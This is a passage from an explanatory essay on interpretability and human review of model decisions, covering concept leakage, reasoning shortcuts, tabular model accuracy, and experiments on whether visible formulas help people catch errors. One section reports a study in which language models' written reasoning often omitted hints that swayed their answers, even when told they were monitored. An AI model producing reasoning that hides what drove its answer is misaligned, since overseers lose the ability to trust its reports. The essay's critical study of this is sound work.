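An auditor often can't reproduce a model's decisions from a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time, one in ten of the decisions the auditor recomputes will differ from the model's. Some explanations can't be used to recompute decisions at all. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. Rudin shows two such maps for one picture, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they are so similar that nobody could work out the label from either.

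A dispute over COMPAS provides a real example of the misleading race-based explanation that Rudin warns about. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple linear model that used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race directly. Someone able to run COMPAS could investigate by submitting the same defendant twice and changing only the race.

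### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck model is supposed to decide from its named concepts alone. In many designs, though, the first step passes on a score for each concept, such as 0.95 for bone spurs, instead of a yes or no. The score can carry information that the concept doesn't, a problem known as concept leakage.

Suppose every knee in a set of x-rays has bone spurs, and half have severe arthritis while the rest have mild arthritis. A yes-or-no label for bone spurs can't separate the severe cases from the mild ones. But if the network has learned to give bone spurs a score of 0.95 in severe cases and 0.75 in mild ones, the next step can use the score to separate them. A radiologist would see "bone spurs" on the screen for both kinds of patient, agree with it each time, and not know what the network had used to distinguish them.

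*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the final answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the remaining uncertainty, which one can measure in bits. In the knee example, c leaves one bit of uncertainty, because severe and mild are equally likely. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

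*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates the effect with artificial datasets whose concepts were designed to contain no information about the answer. A model that used scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers converted each score to a yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the same as guessing.

Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that a model can predict its concepts accurately and still leak, and that leakage doesn't directly affect performance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer describe the pictures, and training the model again. A model that really decides from its concepts should then do no better than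 guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on images from ten categories. The paper's own model passed. An earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its last step picked up information about the categories from continuous concept scores.

An auditor can detect leakage by recomputing grades if the display shows only yes or no for each concept, because two patients with identical concepts will sometimes get different grades. If the display shows the exact scores and the last step is a simple sum, the recomputed grade will match the model's, so the auditor has to ask what a score such as 0.95 represents. Leakage also makes it risky to correct concepts by hand, since someone who changes the bone-spur score may unknowingly change the model's estimate of severity too.

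Some designs also let information from the image bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats these bypasses as another source of leakage. An auditor with white-box access can look for one by changing the image while holding the concept scores fixed and checking whether the decision changes.

### A readable rule with unreadable inputs

A self-driving system may have a rule that anyone can follow and still depend on a network that nobody can. BDD-OIA, a research dataset of frames from driving videos, describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether there is a red light or a pedestrian. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives the rule for turning left, which in words is roughly:

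- The car can turn if there is a left lane, a green left lane or traffic to follow on the left.
- The car cannot turn if there is no left lane, an obstacle on the left or a solid line on the left.
- It turns left if the first condition holds and the second does not.

A person can work through the rule in seconds once they know the concepts. But a neural network supplies those concepts from the camera image, and reading the rule can't show whether the network got them right.

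A network can learn the wrong concepts and still produce the right actions. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), models trained on a driving dataset can confuse pedestrians with red lights, because both mean "stop" in every training example. The car stops either way, so its driving looks fine. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains how this becomes dangerous when someone changes the rule. Suppose an ambulance may now drive on in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. If the network classifies a pedestrian as a red light, the system detects no pedestrian and the ambulance drives on. The person who wrote the new rule could check every line of it without finding the fault.

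To find such a fault, an auditor has to compare the network's concepts with the scenes, especially scenes where one concept appears without another, such as a pedestrian with no red light. The dataset's labels aren't a safe substitute for looking at the scenes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) found that BDD-OIA marks pedestrians as present when they caused the car to stop, but not in a similar scene where the car was stopping for a red light. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly would report no pedestrians in the second scene, even though people were crossing in front of the car.

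### Rudin's case for readable models, and the cost in accuracy

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Rudin argued that explanations can be wrong about the model, as in the COMPAS dispute, and that they add work because anyone who suspects an error has to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation. An opaque score is also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and leaves the judge to consider it, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about this omission, which they could see in a readable formula.

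More controversially, Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures. Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team made significant gains by interpreting the results and then correcting the data. Rudin accepts that interpretable models often take more computing and expertise to build.

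*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) observes that many practitioners are reluctant to take that route because they expect to lose accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested that expectation in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024) by comparing seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data.

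Newer opaque models have made the objection stronger. TabArena is a benchmark of 51 datasets on which researchers compare prediction methods. Its Elo ratings, like those in chess, reflect how often one method beats another, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of the time. "Improvability" measures how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset is, on average. *TabAbax* (2026) reports these results for 99 methods, including the following four:

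| Method | Readable? | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model (a large network trained in advance) | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees | No | 1,368 | 18% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model | Yes, one curve at a time | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model | Yes | 949 | 35% |

The additive model is close to LightGBM, the kind of competitor Rudin had in mind. But Kumo-Tabular would beat the additive model on almost every dataset, and the additive model's error is very roughly a fifth higher. This gap is fairly recent. *TabArena* (2025), the benchmark's original paper, gave the additive model a similar rating, 1,236, but the top-rated method in its main comparison had only 1,569. Ratings from different line-ups are only roughly comparable.

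An average over 51 datasets is a poor guide to any one of them. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression with TabPFN, another foundation model, on nine medical classification tasks. It measures AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. On eight tasks the scores differed by at most 0.016, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on two of them. On the ninth, a kidney disease task, logistic regression scored 0.688 and TabPFN scored 0.818. A hospital that chose logistic regression for its readability would lose almost no predictive performance on the first eight tasks but a great deal on the ninth.

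Such losses can occur when the outcome depends on several inputs acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on such data because they sum separate contributions. A different readable model may do better. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36 out of 1, but a decision tree scored 0.93, close to the 0.97 of XGBoost, an opaque method. The best choice is hard to predict. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found no stable ranking of readable methods across 79 classification datasets.

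Rudin is right that interpretable models aren't always less accurate than black boxes, but the evidence no longer supports assuming that they're as accurate, so an organisation has to measure the difference on its own data. Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This fits the recent results better because it would reveal the difference in accuracy in each case.

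If the readable model is less accurate, human correction has to make up the difference. Suppose an opaque alternative to the pneumonia model is wrong for 8% of patients. The doctor in the earlier example, who caught 60 of the pneumonia model's 100 errors, only cut its error rate from 10% to 8.5%, which is still worse than the opaque model with no review. With the same number of false overrides, the doctor would have to catch more than 65 errors to beat the opaque model. Editing the readable model might close the gap with less work, because an edit also applies to later patients.

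### Written reasoning from language models

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. A person can't recompute the answer from this text, and the network can respond to things that aren't in it, so the text isn't an inspectable process even though it reads like one.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, January 2026) tested for such influences in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each of the main experiment's 5,788 trials, a model answered a multiple-choice question that contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags that marked the wrong answer as verified, and others were statements that a user who is usually correct believed it. Mehta then searched the written reasoning for any mention of the hint.

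With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials (20.7%). The rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, though Qwen3-235B had only 57 trials across all conditions. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change the overall rate (21.8%). But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials.

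The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and leaving out something that didn't affect the answer is not a serious fault in an explanation. The more relevant trials are the 1,281 in which the model chose the hinted answer. In 382 of these, or 30%, its reasoning didn't mention the hint. The 30% includes trials in which Mehta had told the models to report hints, and they always did, so the share under the other instructions must be higher. On the other hand, a model may sometimes have picked the hinted answer through an ordinary mistake.

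Mehta calls the omissions deliberate, which goes beyond the evidence. The follow-up question mentioned hints, so, as Mehta acknowledges, a model might have said yes without having used the hint earlier. The search for mentions also relied on automatic word and phrase matching, and nobody checked the results by hand.

Instructing the models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100% in the main experiment, but models given this instruction also reported a hint in 68.2% of control trials that contained none. In another test, the same instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the share of trials in which models followed the hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. A reviewer therefore can't solve the problem just by asking for fuller reasoning. Inserting a hint is more useful because it can show that something affects the answer whether or not the model mentions it.

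### Whether correct explanations improve understanding

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) tested how much it matters to people when explanations are wrong about the model, in an experiment with 200 participants. Each participant saw a series of wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. A coloured highlight marked the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. Participants had to work out for themselves that a peak in that part meant Class A and a valley meant Class B.

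The study used no real AI. The researchers had created the lines, so they knew where the highlight belonged and could move it by a chosen amount. Depending on the group, it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

| Overlap between highlight and true region | Average share of correct predictions |
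|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right. People did clearly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a fully correct highlight (100%), but the difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. With 70% overlap or less, nobody got more than three-quarters of the predictions right.

Of the 51 participants given a perfectly placed highlight, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. This probably reflects a limit of highlights more than of readable models, because a highlight shows people where to look but not what to look for, whereas a points score gives them the whole rule. The result does not establish whether people would notice a mistake in a rule they can read in full.

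The participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% of the group with 55% overlap, although on average these groups did little better than guessing. To establish that an explanation is correct, a hospital therefore has to compare it with what the system does, not just ask its doctors whether it makes sense to them.

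## Finding a bad decision by reading how it was made

Suppose the hospital has confirmed that the formula on the pneumonia model's display is the whole system and that the inputs match the patients' charts. A doctor can now see why the patient who scored 0.168 is going home, but still has to notice that the patient should stay, because a correct calculation can produce a bad decision with nothing in the calculation to show that it is bad.

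### What the reader compares the process with

The sum −3.0 + 0.9 + 1.2 − 0.7 = −1.6 is correct. If the three facts were labeled A, B and C on the screen, a careful reader could recompute the score and would have no reason to object to it. A doctor can object because one of the facts is labeled "asthma" and the doctor knows about lungs.

Baer and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's labels for wavy lines. These people were in that reader's position and could not have caught the AI in a mistake, because sorting peaks from valleys is neither sensible nor silly.

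The knowledge a reader needs depends on the fault. A doctor can find a mistyped age by comparing the input with the chart. To find that the model leaves out something relevant, such as that the patient lives alone and can't stand up, the doctor has to look at the patient. Finding a bad term takes medical knowledge, and sometimes more. A doctor can see from medical knowledge alone that the asthma term is odd, but to conclude that it is dangerous, the doctor also has to know that the asthma patients in the records had received intensive care, and realise that sending the next one home would take away the treatment that kept the death rate low.

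A bad term doesn't always produce a bad decision. Suppose the asthma term should be zero. Removing it raises the score of every patient with asthma, but it changes the decision for only one of the model's four kinds of asthma patient, those over 65 with low blood pressure. The model sends the other three kinds home whether or not the term is included. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) warns that someone who sees faulty reasoning may reject a correct answer. A doctor who overrode the model for every patient with asthma would make that mistake with three of the four kinds. The doctor can avoid it by recalculating the score without the suspect term before objecting to the decision.

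### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people that tested whether seeing how a model works helps people notice mistakes. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw the same model without it.

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They could see eight facts about each apartment, such as its size, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway, and most of them also had a model's prediction. The simpler of two models used only two of the facts:

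price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One group saw this formula and its predictions, and another saw only the predictions. Two more groups saw predictions from a model that used all eight facts, one group with its formula and one without. The two models were about equally accurate, and their rounded predictions agreed on nearly all the apartments in the test, so differences between the groups' answers came from what people could see of the model.

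The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Everyone practised on 10 apartments and learned their real prices. Then, for each of 12 new apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the models value them too highly. The researchers made up one of them, a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula values it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, and anyone looking at the formula could see that $700,000 of that is for the second and third bathrooms.

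Nevertheless, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less, and their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people who saw only the prediction. At least some of them understood the model, because the group with the two-input formula was the best at guessing what it would predict. On the ten ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than its users, people with the two-input formula followed it no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input model.

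The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The groups strayed from the model's prediction for it by similar amounts, although a later analysis found that people shown a formula guessed further from the true price. People with no model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | How far people corrected the model's large mistakes |
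|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | The basic design | Less with a visible formula, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Less with a visible formula, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing about the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that an apartment was unusual | Less with a visible formula and no warning; no significant difference with a warning |

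### Why a visible formula got in the way

The second experiment makes it unlikely that New York's unusual prices caused the result. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest information overload instead. A screen full of coefficients takes up attention that people would otherwise give to the apartment, so they don't notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

The researchers also suspected a second cause. In the first two experiments, people had just written down a guess at the model's prediction, which could pull their own estimate towards that guess. People who could see the formula guessed high, because the formula gives a high number. People who couldn't see it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower, and their own estimates stayed nearer to that guess.

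The fourth experiment removed this second cause by not asking participants to guess. It used only the two-input model and added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the formula values at $1,140,000. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula put them at essentially no disadvantage.

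That fits the overload account, but the researchers didn't measure where people looked. Another possible explanation is that a formula makes a price feel justified, and a warning would weaken that feeling too. The first two experiments give the overload account a little more support. People with the eight-input formula did worst at guessing the model's predictions, at following them on ordinary apartments and at pricing those apartments, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after they had seen the data.

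The participants were laypeople paid a flat fee, and few of them could have known how much a third bathroom adds to an apartment's price. A doctor knows much more about asthma. The experiments also asked participants to price apartments, not to look for faults in the model. The researchers did have to look for faults, and the visible formula helped them greatly. They read the coefficient for bathrooms, saw that it would overvalue extra ones, and designed the unusual apartments around that error. Similarly, a doctor who has a free afternoon and instructions to find faults may well spot the asthma term, but overlook it the next morning with a patient waiting.

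### Checking an answer and working it out again

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a single decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They have in mind problems whose answers are much quicker to check than to find. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but a person can check a highlighted route in seconds by seeing whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations don't allow such a quick check. If a model highlights the words that led it to call a film review positive, the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether it is positive.

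Fok and Weld gathered 29 earlier results to support the theory. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone every time. In 21, the explanation didn't allow this, and the combination never beat both. In the remaining three, the combination beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is very tidy, perhaps because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were in. Experiments that vary how much effort checking takes provide better evidence.

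*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five such studies with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one of them, correctly 80% of the time. Some people saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where tracing a route is much less work than solving the maze, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers.

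The form of the explanation also mattered. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") did no better than no route. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, raising the payment for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong answers. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right, so a reviewer who accepts everything isn't necessarily careless and may find that checking takes more effort than it's worth.

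Mazes suit the theory unusually well because each has one certain answer and the researchers made the explanations perfect. The pneumonia formula is harder to use this way. A doctor can easily check its arithmetic, but errors are rarely there. To check the decision itself, the doctor has to examine the patient, which means making the decision again from scratch. For this reason, Fok and Weld think that for an isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less than whether it helps someone verify the answer.

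A faithful display shows the doctor which few facts decided the case. The doctor can then open the chart and confirm in a minute that the blood pressure is low and that the asthma entry belongs to this patient. Inspection therefore makes wrong inputs much easier to find, but it does little to help the doctor find a fact that the formula leaves out.

Recent work on language models also suggests that explanations are more useful when people have something to check them against. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations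 did not increase over-reliance, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes directly measuring whether a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Committing to a judgement first

An easy check doesn't help if people skip it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people stop and think. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made a recommendation each time, but in a quarter of the cases it was wrong because it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate on the plate. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised,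 so people could find the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its recommendation and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. People with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same meals. Other participants had to decide before they saw the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Together, these groups were right 27% of the time, so the interruptions recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

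The three methods didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment isn't evidence that deciding first works better than a pause. They also made little difference to overall results. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with an interruption and 56% without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that people also relied less on correct recommendations. The interruptions therefore seem to have raised both the detection rate and the false override rate.

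Interruptions may also do less for people who don't enjoy mental effort. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, interruptions led people who enjoy it to make significantly more fully correct choices on cases the AI got wrong, but produced no significant improvement in the others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy mental effort.

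The third apartment experiment is more encouraging. People estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those with a visible formula then corrected its mistakes about as well as everyone else. But in a pilot for that experiment, people estimated each price just before they saw the model's prediction for that apartment, and those with the two-input formula gave first estimates that were already closer to the predictions they hadn't yet seen. They had probably learned the formula from earlier apartments and begun to use it themselves.

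The same thing could happen to a doctor who has used the pneumonia formula for a year and now sees asthma as a reassuring sign even before opening the program. Writing down a judgement first would then not help the doctor catch the model's mistake, because the judgement would contain the same mistake.

### Readable advice and how far people follow it

Reading a model's workings may also change how much people trust its advice in general. *Are you sure?* (Burkart, Robert and Huber, 2020) asked 80 people to predict the final grades of Portuguese school students on a scale from 0 to 20. They made a first prediction, received a model's advice and could then revise. The study measured the weight they gave the advice, which is how far they moved towards it divided by the distance between their first prediction and the advice. Someone who starts at 10, is advised 14 and settles on 12 has given the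 advice a weight of 0.5.

One group of 20 had a readable linear model. The other three groups had a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to follow. One of these three groups got no explanation, another got the main reasons for the model's output in the case at hand, and the third got explanations for three typical students.

| Advice | Model's average error | Weight given to the advice | Average error of people's final predictions |
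|---|---|---|---|
| Readable linear model | 4.64 | 0.59 | 5.12 |
| Random forest, unexplained | 2.90 | 0.42 | 4.51 |
| Random forest with reasons for the case | 2.90 | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| Random forest with three typical students | 2.90 | 0.55 | 3.93 |

Burkart and colleagues conclude that people did not make more use of the readable model than of the opaque ones. This is true of the explained forests, but people gave significantly more weight to the readable model's advice than to the unexplained forest's, even though the readable model was much less accurate. The groups were small, and accuracy and readability varied together, so the study can't separate their effects. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared models that were about equally accurate and found no significant difference in weight of advice between the short visible formula and the opaque eight-input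 model.

A larger recent experiment also found little effect. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. They could get help from an additive model with an average error of about 80 bicycles, and some of them saw the model's curves. Those who saw the curves chose the model slightly more often and made slightly smaller errors than the rest, but neither difference was statistically significant.

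### A case in which people beat a flawed model

The most favourable result comes from a small study that used the same kind of task. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained an additive model on too little data so that it would make mistakes a layperson might notice, such as predicting more rentals at high wind speeds. The researchers showed all 42 participants the model's curves and warned them that it was imperfect. The participants then practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and learned the true answer each time.

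On new cases, participants' average error was 99 bicycles, compared with 121 for the model. They correctly answered 33% of the questions about where the model went wrong, compared with 17% for guessing, so even after more than an hour with the model, they usually couldn't point to its faults. An assistant that answered questions about the model in conversation was no more useful than a page of written guidance.

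The study had no group without the curves, so it can't show that reading them helped. Participants may have already known that few local people cycle in a gale. Still, the conditions were very different from the apartment experiments. Participants in this study understood the subject, expected mistakes, and had practised on cases where the model failed. Those in the apartment experiments had practised only on ordinary apartments and saw the unusual ones at the end, without warning in most of the experiments.

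None of the experiments that compared the same model with and without its formula found a reliable benefit from showing it, so a hospital has no grounds for assuming one. Visible workings made people worse at catching mistakes only in the apartment experiments, and only when people had neither made their own judgment first nor received a warning, so the experiments don't establish that this usually happens.

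### Conditions under which inspection helps

The evidence supports six conditions, some much better than others.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reader has outside knowledge | People who understood cycling weather beat a flawed rental model (Kruschel and colleagues) | Everyone saw the curves, so knowledge alone may explain the result |
| Checking is cheaper than deciding afresh | A highlighted route helped in hard mazes but not in easier ones (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Each maze had one certain answer |
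| The process is short enough to follow | The visible eight-input formula gave the worst results on ordinary apartments (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | An analysis after the fact, and people missed large mistakes with the short formula too |
| The reader has enough time | A 30-second wait was one of three interruptions that helped people resist bad advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | The experiment never put anyone under a deadline |
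| Something draws attention to unusual cases | A warning removed the disadvantage of a visible formula (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | The researchers knew in advance which cases to flag |
| The reader has already made a judgement | People who priced apartments first corrected a visible model as well as an opaque one (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Comes from comparing separate experiments, and similar methods failed in psychiatric decisions |

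The condition about time rests mostly on common sense and older research on groups. Fok and Weld cite findings that a group member with the right answer can convince the others only if they have enough ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. A doctor who disagrees with a score has a similar task, even if they only have to convince themselves.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. The bail judges had a short score, training and legal knowledge, and most of them still overrode the score badly. Similarly, a warning that a patient is unusual is useless to someone who doesn't know why that patient's combination of features matters.

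### A review procedure with planted errors

A hospital could build the conditions into the way doctors review the pneumonia model's decisions:

1. The doctor examines the patient and records a decision, with the main reason for it, before the program shows a score.
2. The program then shows the score and each contribution to it, and puts every input beside the record it came from. The doctor checks the inputs first, because that takes the least time.
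3. If the patient belongs to a group that was rare in the data behind the model, the program says so and names the unusual combination.
4. If the doctor and the model disagree, the doctor looks for a wrong input, an important fact that the formula leaves out, or a term that makes no medical sense. For a suspect term, the doctor recalculates the score without it.
5. The doctor overrides the model only if the problem changes the decision, but reports a suspect term in any case, so that someone can examine it properly.

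If the doctor and the model agree because they share a mistake, the procedure gives the doctor no reason to look further. It is also slow because the doctor makes a full decision every time, so a busy department might use it only for flagged patients and a random sample of the rest.

The hospital can't judge from patients' outcomes alone whether the procedure works. About one in six patients with a true risk of 0.168 will die, so a death after a discharge doesn't prove that the discharge was a mistake. Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applicants, one of whom repays while the other defaults. The hospital can avoid this problem by planting errors, because it then knows the right answer beforehand. The maze and meal experiments also used planted errors to measure how often people accepted bad advice.

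The hospital takes closed cases from past years, changes the names, tampers with some of them, and adds them all to the doctors' queue. One case might have an asthma entry from another patient's file. Another might have a decisive fact in the nurse's notes that the formula ignores, and a third might use a formula with an altered term. The hospital also needs cases in which the model is right, including some that look odd, such as a young patient whose score includes the suspicious asthma term but who should still go home. Doctors know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones they are, and the program intercepts every test decision before anyone acts on it.

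The share of planted errors that doctors override estimates the detection rate, and the share of correct decisions they override estimates the false override rate. It's best to report the detection rate separately for each type of error. If a test contains equal numbers of swapped entries and bad terms, a doctor who catches 90% of the swapped entries and 10% of the bad terms has an overall rate of 50%, which doesn't show that the doctor misses most of the bad terms.

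Small tests give imprecise estimates. If doctors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, it narrows to between 50% and 69%. Measuring the false override rate, the share of right decisions that doctors wrongly override, takes many more cases because the rate has to be so low. If the model is wrong 10% of the time and doctors catch 60% of its errors, review reduces errors only if the false override rate is below 6.7%. Suppose doctors override 5 of 100 right decisions. The interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so the hospital still can't tell whether review reduces errors. With 50 out of 1,000, the interval is roughly 3.8% to 6.5%, just below the 6.7% limit. Few hospitals could test a single doctor on that many cases, so they would have to pool the results of a whole department.

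A test with many planted errors may also exaggerate the detection rate, because someone who meets a mistake in every fourth or fifth case is probably more alert than a doctor whose model is wrong once in fifty. Vasconcelos and colleagues made the AI wrong in 6 of every 30 mazes, and Buçinca and colleagues in 3 of every 12 meals. Planting fewer errors gives a more accurate figure but takes longer. At two planted errors per 100 cases, doctors have to review 5,000 cases to see 100 planted errors.

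With little extra work, the same test can measure whether reading the formula helps. In a random half of the test cases, the program hides the formula and shows only the score and the patient's records. If doctors catch more errors when they can see the formula, without overriding more right decisions, the hospital should keep it on the screen. If they catch fewer, as the apartment buyers did, the hospital can hide the formula until a doctor asks for it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. The search for bad terms can then be left to people who have time to read the formula without a patient waiting.

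## Correcting a single decision

A doctor who disagrees with the pneumonia model's decision to send a patient home can fix a wrong input or override the decision. In some systems, a reviewer can also correct intermediate steps. Each of these changes can keep the patient in hospital, but they require different knowledge from the reviewer and leave different records.

### Inputs, steps and final decisions

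Fixing an input, such as an asthma entry from another patient's file, takes the least judgement because the doctor only has to establish one fact. The record contains the old entry, the new entry and the document that supports the change, so anyone can check it later. The fix also helps other people who use the file, such as a pharmacist.

Accurate inputs don't help when the formula itself is wrong. A doctor who wants to admit a patient with asthma could get that result by deleting the accurate asthma entry from the patient's file. This secretly overrides the decision, which is worse than overriding it openly because it makes the file false and hides the faulty term from anyone who might edit the formula.

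The pneumonia model has no intermediate steps, but systems that start from an image often do. A radiologist who corrects one of these steps only has to recognise a bone spur on an x-ray, not decide how much it matters. Engineers can then see from the record which part of the system failed.

An override is the only correction that works when the decisive fact is not in the system, for instance that the patient is confused and lives alone. It relies entirely on the reviewer's judgement of the whole case, and it leaves the least detailed record of any correction. The log shows that the model chose discharge and the doctor chose admission, but it doesn't include the doctor's reason unless the doctor writes it down.

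| Correction | What the reviewer has to get right | When it can't help | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an input | One fact about the case | The rule is wrong or leaves something out | Old value, new value and source |
| Correct a step | One intermediate finding | The relevant finding isn't among the steps | Which finding was wrong |
| Override | The whole decision | The reviewer judges the case no better than the system | Only the disagreement, unless someone adds a reason |

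### Correcting a concept

In a concept bottleneck model, a network predicts concepts from the input, such as an x-ray, and a second part of the model uses them to make a decision. To correct a decision, the reviewer checks the concepts against the input and replaces any that are wrong. The second part then makes a new decision from the corrected concepts.

Here is a small model, with invented numbers, that estimates whether arthritis in a knee is severe:

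log-odds of severe arthritis = −3.0 + 1.2 (if there are bone spurs) + 2.4 (if the joint space is narrow) + 0.4 (if there is calcification)

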